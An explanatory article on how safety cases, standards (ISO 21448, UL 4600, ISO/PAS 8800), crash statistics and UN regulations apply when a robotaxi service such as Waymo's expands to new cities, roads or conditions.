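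Both figures therefore depend on conditions in the old domain. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s². It needs 57 m to stop from 35 mph, so detecting the sign at 80 m is more than enough. From 45 mph it needs 91 m, and a detector that has passed every test at 80 m may still detect the sign too late. Or suppose the company tolerates one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles. In a city with 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the detector can miss 1 in 500. If the next city has 2,000, it can miss only 1 in 2,000, even though the signs look the same. The company can still use the old test images, but it has to lower the maximum miss rate to a quarter of the old one.

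A large change can reopen hundreds of claims, so engineers need to prioritize them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method in which each reopened claim carries an estimate of the effort needed to produce new evidence. Engineers rank the claims by this effort and by how critical they are to safety, then decide whether each needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review. Software can rerun the checks that take little effort, so people can focus on the high-stakes claims.

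*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds an audit of the impact analysis and the procedure for updating the safety case. Such an audit can establish that the procedure is sound, but it is much less likely to find a difference between two cities that none of the engineers thought of.

Such omissions are the main weakness of this approach. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a description of the operating domain reflects what people understand about how conditions vary, and that developers then use it to shape data collection, testing and deployment. Anything they leave out of the description will probably be missing from the training data and tests too, so a good test result offers no reassurance about it. When a system moves abroad, comparing ODDs will miss differences in behaviour, so engineers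 also have to compare traffic codes and local driving habits.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A self-driving car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases for both driver assistance and automated driving systems. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software faults.

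ISO 21448 traces such a crash to a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit to what the system can do, and a triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

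A self-driving car can become less safe when it moves to a new domain, even if nobody changes the car. It may already have an insufficiency that nothing in the old domain triggered. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, and such a sign may be common abroad.

Under ISO 21448, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres, and then a validation target that would show the system meets it, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO notes that the validation target depends on the market and its driving scenarios, so a developer can't simply carry over the target it met at home. If the risk is too high, the developer can modify the system, restrict its use or have it hand over control. The developer then updates the specification and repeats the analysis.

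The two standards can treat the same hazard very differently. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a hands-off driving feature for motorways. A car on an ordinary road beside the motorway mistakenly determines that it is on the motorway and offers the driver the feature. Under ISO 26262, they assigned this hazard no special safety level because the driver is still responsible. But the possible injuries are severe and a driver cannot always prevent them, so ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. A developer who looked only at the ISO 26262 ratings when widening an ODD would miss this hazard.

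### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human intervention. According to UL, the safety organisation behind it, the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address. It does not prescribe any particular technology. The catalogue entry from ANSI, the American standards institute, says that the standard's long lists of prompts are deliberately incomplete and that design teams must add whatever is relevant to their own ODD. A team with a new ODD therefore has to extend the lists again.

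UL 4600 also makes it harder to ignore awkward situations. An extract from GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, describes a crowd spilling into the street at a fire, with hoses across the road, dead traffic lights and injured people calling robotaxis to get to hospital. If a system needs orderly surroundings to drive safely, its safety case must explicitly exclude such scenes. Jama Software, which sells tools for managing requirements, reports that UL 4600 also requires updates to address software changes and new operating conditions. This is a vendor's paraphrase, but it is consistent with the rest of the standard.

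ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components. It has one clause on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and another on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the rule as requiring reapproval of any modified AI system before it goes back into operation. This presumably means the developer's own release decision, since an authority's approval is separate. The standard also calls for links in both directions between each safety requirement and the data that serve it. If operating in Lyon adds a requirement to yield to trams, an assessor should be able to trace that requirement to the tram recordings, and any of those recordings back to the requirement.

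*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that a deployed vehicle should never operate under an invalid safety argument. The company therefore has to finish revising its safety case before its first driverless trip in the new domain.

### Fraunhofer IESE's metamodel

The standards do not settle how to find everything that a change affects. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering research centre Fraunhofer IESE, found no established method for modelling and documenting ODDs in a form that suits safety work, and no guidance on how much detail an ODD needs. It considers three kinds of change: a service that starts small and grows, a system that moves from Japan to Europe, and a warehouse vehicle that its owner wants to use on public roads.

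Its solution is a metamodel, a set of rules for what a model of the environment may contain and how its parts connect to the safety work. Engineers link each element of the environment to the hazards and requirements that depend on it. They also group concrete elements under abstract ones so that elements from different domains can be compared. An algorithm then follows the links from whatever has changed and lists the requirements that need attention.

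The warehouse vehicle's engineers have linked "warehouse worker" to a requirement to stop for people and filed the term under the abstract concept "Humans at Risk". On the public road, "pedestrian" comes under the same concept, so the algorithm finds the old requirement and proposes it for review. It can't do this if nobody has entered the links. Engineers still have to notice why the old evidence for the requirement falls short, since warehouse workers are trained adults in bright vests and a pedestrian may be a four-year-old.

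Fraunhofer IESE has tried the approach in industrial projects but gives no figures for how much rework it saves or how many hazards it misses. The institute also sells related consulting. In *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024) also argue for consistent use of an ODD metamodel. Their German project, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, is not fully independent of the institute, because one of the paper's editors works there.

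Better evidence supports the complaint about detail. In *From Abstract to Action*, Hillen, Reich and colleagues (2026), from the institute and Hitachi, refined the general headings of ISO 34503 with guiding questions for one hazard analysis, of a delivery vehicle at city junctions. This exposed critical elements that the general headings had missed. It is a single case study, and the team accepts that the method cannot guarantee completeness, but it suggests that two ODDs can match under every standard heading and still differ in something that matters.

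### Regression tests after retraining

The analysis so far assumes that only the domain changes, and it becomes much harder when the car's neural network is retrained too. In conventional software, engineers can often work out which functions a changed line of code affects. But because of catastrophic forgetting, training a neural network on French junctions can alter how it treats a cyclist in Phoenix. The links in a metamodel will not help engineers find this problem, because nothing about Phoenix has changed.

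*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining among the changes that can invalidate existing evidence. Its remedies include regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version, and a direct comparison of the two versions. Each result must be dated and traceable to the earlier version.

Engineers have to compare the old and retrained models scenario by scenario, since an average can hide serious losses. A retrained model that passes 9,920 of 10,000 city scenarios, up from 9,900, may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 new ones. If 30 of those 40 involve children stepping out between parked cars, the company should not release the model. Engineers also need to rerun the scenarios whose result has changed, since simulated traffic often contains randomness, and add fresh scenarios from time to time, or they will gradually tune the model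 to the old ones.

If the company keeps the old model in Phoenix, the evidence for that city still stands.

### Counting scenario coverage

Most of the new tests will be scenario tests. Testers take an event, such as another car cutting in ahead of the robotaxi, and vary its parameters to run many versions in simulation. They repeat some of these versions on a track to check that the simulator is realistic.

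To measure coverage, they can divide the range of each value into bands. Take cut-ins, with four bands for the robotaxi's speed (up to 35 mph, 35–45, 45–55 and 55–65), four for the difference in speed and five for the gap. That makes 80 combinations, and:

coverage = combinations tested / combinations possible in the new ODD

A robotaxi that has driven only on streets up to 35 mph can have filled at most 20 of the 80 (25 percent). Yet its old test report could truthfully list cut-ins as fully covered. Whether anyone notices the gap depends on the level of detail, which is one reason Fraunhofer IESE's complaint matters.

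Counting combinations treats them all as equally common. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress that a domain consists of how often scenarios occur as well as which ones are possible. Testers can therefore weight each combination by its frequency:

weighted coverage = Σ (frequency of each combination that testers have covered)

If 95 percent of cut-ins on the new freeways happen above 35 mph, the old tests, which stop at that speed, cover at most 5 percent of them when coverage is weighted by frequency. The weighted figure is the better guide to everyday driving, but a developer can bring it close to 100 percent without testing any rare, deadly cases, so it's worth reporting the unweighted figure too.

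Coverage measures how much has been tested, whether or not the system passed. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers following ISO 21448 break the overall acceptance criterion down into a target for each class of scenario, with a required coverage and level of statistical confidence. Both measures apply only to scenarios that have already been identified. ISO 21448 has a separate evaluation for unknown hazardous scenarios, and finding those takes a lot of driving on the new roads.

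### Adding freeways to a city robotaxi

The robotaxi in the earlier example may use only dry city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph. Its company wants to add freeways at up to 65 mph, still in dry weather. To list the new hazards, the company can draw on a SOTIF analysis of lane changing and lane centring for a generic Level 3 highway system, published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. But in a Level 3 system a person can take over when alerted, so hazards that were tolerable there may not be tolerable in a robotaxi.

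The distances below assume a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s². The following gap also assumes that the car in front brakes harder, at 8 m/s².

| Part of the ODD | Hazard | Revised requirement | Old evidence | To fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 65 mph | Hitting debris or a stopped car | Detect it 85 m ahead, up from 28 m | Void beyond the distances tested | Track tests with small, dark objects |
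| Fast traffic in the same lane | Hitting a car that brakes hard | Keep 32 m behind, up from 13 m | Void above 35 mph | Simulation, with a sample on the track |
| Lanes where stopping is dangerous | A crash from behind after a failure | Reach a shoulder or an exit | Void | Deliberate sensor and computer failures on a track |
| People beside broken-down cars | Hitting one of them | Recognise people at freeway distances | Reusable with an argument, at short range only | Recordings of people on shoulders, by day and night |
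| Streets running beside a freeway | Driving at 65 mph on a 35 mph street | Tell the two roads apart | Void: the old car had no freeway mode | Drives on parallel roads and ramps, with added GPS errors |
| City streets, unchanged | All the old ones | None | Reusable, unless the model has changed | Regression tests after any retraining |

The parallel street is the easiest row to miss, since it is a city street well inside the old ODD. It becomes dangerous only because the car can now enter freeway mode there by mistake.

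If a gap in the evidence is too expensive to fill, the company can narrow its plan, for instance by driving on freeways only in daylight until it has enough recordings of people on the shoulder at night.

Suppose the company later adds rain after testing it thoroughly on city streets. It now has evidence for rain and for freeways, but not for freeways in the rain. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes how a safe following distance can become unsafe when rain starts. If the wet road cuts the robotaxi's braking to 4 m/s² and that of the car in front to 6 m/s², the safe gap at 65 mph grows from 32 m to 50 m. A robotaxi dropping back from 32 m at 2 m/s is too close for nine seconds. Fraunhofer's researchers therefore check whether the car could still brake hard enough during that time and how soon it will be safe again. If the results fall outside set limits,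 the car has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Releasing in stages

Some evidence can come only from operating in the new place, so developers open a service in stages. Each stage changes how people use the system, often without changing the ODD. When a company replaces the safety driver with remote staff, for example, the streets, speeds and weather stay the same, so comparing ODDs does not reveal the change. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that advises AV developers, proposes covering such changes in a second document, a "concept of operations", which sets out how trips start, what remote staff do and how the service will grow. A change to either the ODD or the concept of operations then prompts a review, and each stage gets its own safety case within a common framework.

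*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the readiness review that Waymo holds before it approves a new stage. Waymo then monitors the vehicles to see whether they meet the metrics it relied on for the approval. It committed to the same process for new environments and operating conditions. The evidence comes from simulation, closed courses and public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The process is sensible, but Waymo decides for itself whether its vehicles are ready.

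Waymo's launch in Denver illustrates these stages. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports that Waymo spent several months mapping roads, training the driving system, building local teams and talking to residents. In summer 2026, Waymo announced driverless rides for employees only, with public rides expected later that year. The first service area includes the RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek neighbourhoods, and Waymo hopes to add the airport.

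Mapping shows lane layouts, signs and unusual junctions, which is enough to start comparing ODDs, but it shows little about how the car will drive in Denver or how people there will react to it.

Supervised driving shows both, and it is the first real check on whether the impact analysis missed something. But when the safety driver brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have braked a moment later. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the intervention, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrian is. Supervised driving also doesn't show whether the car can get out of a dangerous situation on its own, because the safety driver is there to take over.

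Employee-only rides don't have that protection. They can reveal cars that stop and don't move on, slow help from remote staff, or failures to respond correctly when a police officer waves the car through. But employees are unusual passengers because they know the system, have a reason to be patient with it, and few of them will be drunk and fall asleep during the ride. There are also too few of these rides to learn much about rare crashes.

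The season also matters in Denver. Waymo chose the city partly for its snow, and the first riders there get the Ojai, a new vehicle designed for winter weather. Employee rides in summer cannot show how the Ojai handles snow. That evidence has to come from an earlier winter of supervised driving or from another snowy city, and until Waymo has it, the company needs to keep its cars off snowy streets. Waymo can also reuse results from cars with older sensors only if it justifies applying them to the new vehicle.

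Public service brings ordinary passengers, far more trips and enough cars to block one another, so it can expose problems long after launch. During the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, where Waymo was already well established, several of its cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, and witnesses saw another driving towards fireworks. A few employees riding around three neighbourhoods would have been unlikely to discover either problem.

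## How far safety evidence from the old domain counts in the new one

In August 2026, California's utilities commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, including San Diego and Sacramento. In the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, a company spokesperson cites an estimated 94 percent fewer serious-injury collisions over more than 220 million driverless miles. Those miles were driven in other places, and Waymo was still validating its technology in Sacramento.

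Engineers can design a track test or a simulation to examine a known difference between two cities. A mileage record is less specific because it combines all the conditions the cars encountered. How much it shows about safety in a new city depends on how rare the crashes are, how far the cars have already driven there and how similar the two cities are.

### The rule of three

If serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance that a robotaxi company drives *n* miles in a new city without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λ*n*). The same formula gives the chance that recorded drives miss a rare situation.

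With 95 percent confidence, the company can rule out any rate that would have given it less than a 5 percent chance of being this lucky. The highest rate it can't rule out is therefore:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, two million miles without a serious crash give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5 serious crashes per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but this record alone can't show that.

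Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads. Human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles if they were as safe as human drivers, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough for the same comparison. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

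As its fleet has grown, Waymo's total mileage has risen to nearly 275 million miles. But in each new city, the company starts with no miles to use as evidence of safety unless those driven elsewhere count.

### Discounting the old record

A power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, lets a company count its old miles in part. The company multiplies its old crashes and miles by a weight *a* between 0 and 1, then adds the new ones. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 treats them like the new data. With *a* = 0.1, 100 million old miles count as 10 million.

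The calculation describes the unknown crash rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. Here the first grows with the number of crashes and the second with the number of miles. Starting from Gamma(1, 0), which treats all rates as equally plausible, the result is:

crash rate ~ Gamma(1 + *a* · old crashes + new crashes, *a* · old miles + new miles)

Suppose the company had 5 serious crashes in 100 million miles in its old cities and has had none in 2 million miles in the new one. Counting in millions of miles:

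| Weight *a* | Distribution | Average rate per million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamma(6, 102) | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Gamma(3.5, 52) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | Gamma(1.5, 12) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0 | Gamma(1, 2) | 0.50 | 1.5 |

If the old record gets no weight (*a* = 0), the upper bound on the crash rate is the same as under the rule of three. Suppose human drivers in the new city have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. With *a* = 0.5, the company can claim that its system is safer than those drivers, but with *a* = 0.1 it can't, even though the crashes and miles are the same in both cases.

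### Choosing the weight

The new miles are little help in choosing *a*, because a clean record would be unsurprising even in a much more dangerous city. If the new city has the same serious crash rate as the old ones, 0.05 per million miles, the chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash is 90 percent. If its rate is ten times as high, the chance is still 37 percent.

Collecting more data helps less than one would expect in estimating *a*, the weight given to the old data. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) tried to learn *a* from two drug trials with almost identical results. They began with all values of *a* equally likely, and the data hardly changed this. They then proved that even unlimited data in perfect agreement would raise the average value of *a* only from 0.5 to 0.6, although strong disagreement can push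 it towards zero. This is probably because learning how much datasets vary takes many datasets, and here there are only two, however large each one is. They suggest, among other options, fixing *a* using outside knowledge of how similar the datasets are.

A developer has to use the engineering argument to decide how much weight a driving system's safety record from the old domain should get in the new one. A high weight may be defensible if the software, sensors, traffic rules and weather are all the same, but it is not defensible for a move from Phoenix to Lyon, where they are not all the same. The developer could also weight the evidence differently for each kind of crash, since a record of avoiding rear-end collisions probably carries over to Lyon better than a record at unmarked junctions.

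A company that already operates in several cities can measure how much its crash rate varies between them. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, did this for insurers, using 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a single pooled rate did far worse than models that let each city differ. Predictions for cities without any local record were very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11 for Miami.

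These ranges may also be too low. The middle estimates for new cities are around 1 crash per million miles, but the lowest observed rate, in Phoenix, was 2.9. This is most likely because the predictions leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the rate by about six in Jang's model. The model also includes a measure of how similar cities are, based on features such as road layout and population density. In Jang's simulations, about twelve cities were needed to show reliably that this measure predicts crashes better than a simpler one.

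### Conservative Bayesian inference

Gamma(1, 0) treats all crash rates as equally plausible, which no developer launching a robotaxi believes, but replacing it with a more hopeful starting distribution may build in optimism that nothing supports. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this, and engineers have used it for systems such as nuclear protection equipment. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify. Among all the starting distributions consistent with those beliefs, the calculation uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

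Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose that design reviews and simulation make an assessor 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that the car meets an ambitious goal ε, one hundredth of the human death rate. The claim to prove is only that the car's rate is below the human rate, *p*. In the worst case, there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly ε and a 10 percent chance that it is just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. With θ = 0.9 for the initial confidence, *n* miles without a death give:

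confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This method reaches 95 percent confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With an initial confidence of only 10 percent, it takes 476 million miles. It therefore saves miles only if the safety case gives good grounds for confidence beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues then considered moving the car from City A, where it had driven those 69 million miles, to City B. They assumed no deaths in either city and asked how many miles the car would need to drive in City B to support the same claim there.

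| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous than City A | Miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 percent adds 19 million miles to the requirement in City B because the record from City A can't rule out that the car is almost perfect in City A but slightly too dangerous in City B. Only miles in City B count against this possibility. A very long clean record in City A even makes it slightly more likely, since an almost perfect car is the most likely to produce such a record. With these figures and 80 percent confidence, once the City A record is very long, each extra 100 miles there adds about one mile to the requirement in City B.

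The 170 million miles are also more than the 69 million that City A needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that the system met the ambitious goal in City A, but only believed that it was probably no worse in City B. A developer with separate evidence about City B should therefore include it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this in a newer version, which starts with 80 percent confidence in the goal for both domains. Their example is a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of the total instead of 14 percent. They are 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer ones, which is like a weight of 0.12. With 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the confidence in their claim from 84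 to 90 percent, but more winter driving would add little.

Moving from winter to summer is an easy case. A company taking its cars from Phoenix to Denver's snow could hardly be 90 percent confident that conditions there are no worse. The 90 percent figure is also a judgement, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues don't yet have a method for calculating it from the mixes of scenarios in the old and new domains.

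### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat each mile or scenario as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. But the cars in a fleet share their software, so one flaw can affect dozens of them on the same day, for example when a storm floods several underpasses. The 100 million miles may include only a few such storms, which would make them much weaker evidence about flooding than 100 million separate trials.

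The miles also have to be driven in conditions like those of the future service, with the same seasons and no safety driver, and the software is supposed to stay the same. If the company retrains its model for Lyon, it needs to discount the old record for both the new software and the new place. Zhao and colleagues' formula can handle a new software version or a new city if the assessor can justify a figure for the probability that the change made nothing worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of change to future work.

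Minor crashes are an imperfect substitute for scarce data on serious ones, because the two often happen in different ways. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) studied crashes involving human drivers on freeways in five American urban areas. Front-to-rear collisions made up 45 to 53 percent of police-recorded crashes, but only 9 to 23 percent of fatal ones. A self-driving car that rarely hits the vehicle in front may still be bad at avoiding a pedestrian on the freeway.

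### Matching the human benchmark

A self-driving system's crash rate also needs to be compared with that of local human drivers, because human crash rates vary greatly from place to place. Waymo (2026) compared the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States and found that, on all roads except freeways, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is about a third of Memphis's rate and three times Boston's, so a robotaxi that only matched the average would be involved in fatal crashes at about three times the rate of Boston's human drivers.

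Crash rates also vary by road type. Across the 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so a company that compares its freeway driving with human driving on all roads will make its cars look safer than they are. The same problem comes up in the dispute over Tesla's crash comparisons. Freeway benchmarks also have to be local. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, found that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways, compared with 0.7 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with a rate of 1.5 would be well below the human rate in Atlanta but at more than twice the rate in Phoenix.

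Because freeway crashes are rarer, showing an improvement also takes more miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a system that cut fatal freeway crashes by 75 percent would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles to demonstrate this, depending on the city.

Risk also varies within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi service that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with human drivers who do the same, whose average would be 4.8. If the robotaxis have 3 injury crashes per million miles, their rate is slightly above the human city average but 38 percent below the matched average. Waymo adjusts its published benchmarks this way, weighting each part of a city by how much its cars drive there.

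The time of day makes a similar difference. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes a Waymo study of 127 million miles in which human crash rates rose sharply between midnight and 4 a.m. Overnight miles make up about four times as large a share of Waymo's driving as of human driving. Waymo estimates that it avoided 359 injury crashes over the 127 million miles, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Part of its advantage probably comes from driving when many human drivers are tired or drunk, so the same car would have a smaller advantage in a city with less drunk driving.

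### Waymo's record by city

Waymo has published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. They include every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| City | Miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
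| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's highest rate among the five cities is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers. This smaller variation is a good reason to give the old miles substantial weight in another American city with similar streets and weather. It is a much weaker reason in Denver or Lyon, because all five cities are American and none gets much snow.

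The percentage reduction in injury crashes carries over less well than the crash rate, because it also depends on how often local human drivers crash. If Waymo had its usual 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers had 1.0, the reduction would be 33 percent, not 82.

The human benchmark includes an upward adjustment for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 74 percent, but in Los Angeles it would fall from 65 to about 49 percent.

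For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95 percent overall and 100 percent in Atlanta. The Atlanta figure rests on very little data. At the benchmark rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, with a 15 percent chance of having none. By the rule of three, the upper bound for Waymo in Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate. Anyone who believes that Waymo is safer in Atlanta on this measure is partly relying on its record in other cities, which may well be reasonable but is a judgement about the weight *a*.

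Waymo doesn't report deaths separately or publish a freeway comparison, because it hasn't driven enough miles for either to be meaningful. The largest public record of driverless safety therefore can't yet show how safe a city service is when it moves onto freeways.

Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, also studied Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the others don't publish their mileage (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

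### How a pooled rate can hide a worse one

The IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the service was new.

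The Austin result came from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate across the four cities, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result a lot. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 38 times as many miles, are much better, although they count injuries and use a different benchmark. The early result was probably due to chance, but the pooled figure could not have shown this, because it would have been almost the same if there had been a serious safety problem in Austin.

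An invented example shows why. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in both the old cities and the new one:

| Area | Miles | Robotaxi injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cities | 100 million | 50 | 0.50 | 75% lower |
| New city | 2 million | 6 | 3.00 | 50% higher |
| Pooled | 102 million | 56 | 0.55 | 73% lower |

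The new city has only 2 percent of the miles, so its bad result barely affects the total. Even on its own, the result doesn't prove that the car is less safe than human drivers. Human drivers would average 4 crashes over 2 million miles, and an equally safe car would have at least 6 about 21 percent of the time.

The company can find the problem sooner by comparing the new city with its own old record. At the old rate, it would expect 1 crash in 2 million miles, and the chance of 6 or more crashes in that distance would be less than 1 in 1,000. The robotaxis may still be as safe as human drivers there, but the old rate doesn't apply. The company should then stop using the old miles to support its safety claim for the new city and find out what is different.

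Pooling crash data can also hide poor performance on a new road type. Suppose a company's cars have 1.0 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, where human drivers have 2.0, and 0.9 on freeways, where human drivers have 0.7. With equal mileage on both, the company's overall rate falls from 1.0 to 0.95 after it adds freeways. This is 30 percent below the human average of 1.35 for the same mix of roads, even though its cars have a higher injury crash rate than human drivers on freeways.

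## How regulators approve a system for a new area

A company with a finished safety case for a new city may still need permission to drive there. In Europe, an authority approves the type of vehicle, including its driving system, before it goes on sale or into service. Germany and California also approve the area where driverless cars may operate. The US federal government approves neither vehicles nor areas, but lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and intervenes when it finds a defect.

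An operator that starts a robotaxi service in one district soon wants to add another district, a motorway to the airport and perhaps a second country. Under any approval scheme, someone then has to decide whether the first approval still covers the cars.

### Two sets of UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADSs), each under a different treaty. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Both require a safety case. A type-approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving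 Systems* (2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice of a later start, so a developer has to check the position of each country it wants to enter. In the EU, the regulation also has to be published in the Official Journal (European Commission, 2025).

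The GTR sets no such date for manufacturers. The forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each member of the 1998 agreement should then start its own process to bring some or all of it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that a country may conclude that it cannot do this and tell the forum why. The June vote therefore created no new duties for a robotaxi company in Phoenix.

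### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A fixed set of tests could not cover the junctions of every city in the world, though it would be easier to apply. The GTR also has no single performance figure that a system must reach, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

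Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, sets out the main duties. Most of them take on new content when the system moves:

| Duty | What the manufacturer provides | What a new city can change |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | A definition of the conditions in which the ADS can do the whole driving task | Roads, speeds, weather, kinds of road user |
| Safety management system | Audited processes for controlling risk, from design to the end of service | Local staff, remote help, contacts with police |
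| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | Any evidence that depends on the old conditions |
| Traffic rules | Evidence that the ADS obeys them | Priority, signals, lane use |
| Validation | Results from simulation, tracks and real roads | Whether the simulator represents local roads and people |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of safety-related incidents and failures | How often unusual events occur |

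The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but what counts as competent driving varies between countries. A competent driver in Phoenix may turn right on red after stopping, while one in Munich waits unless a green arrow allows the turn. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and account for national differences. They may choose their own method, and no method is presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore compare their cars with quite different hypothetical drivers, and the authority has to judge whether each comparison is fair.

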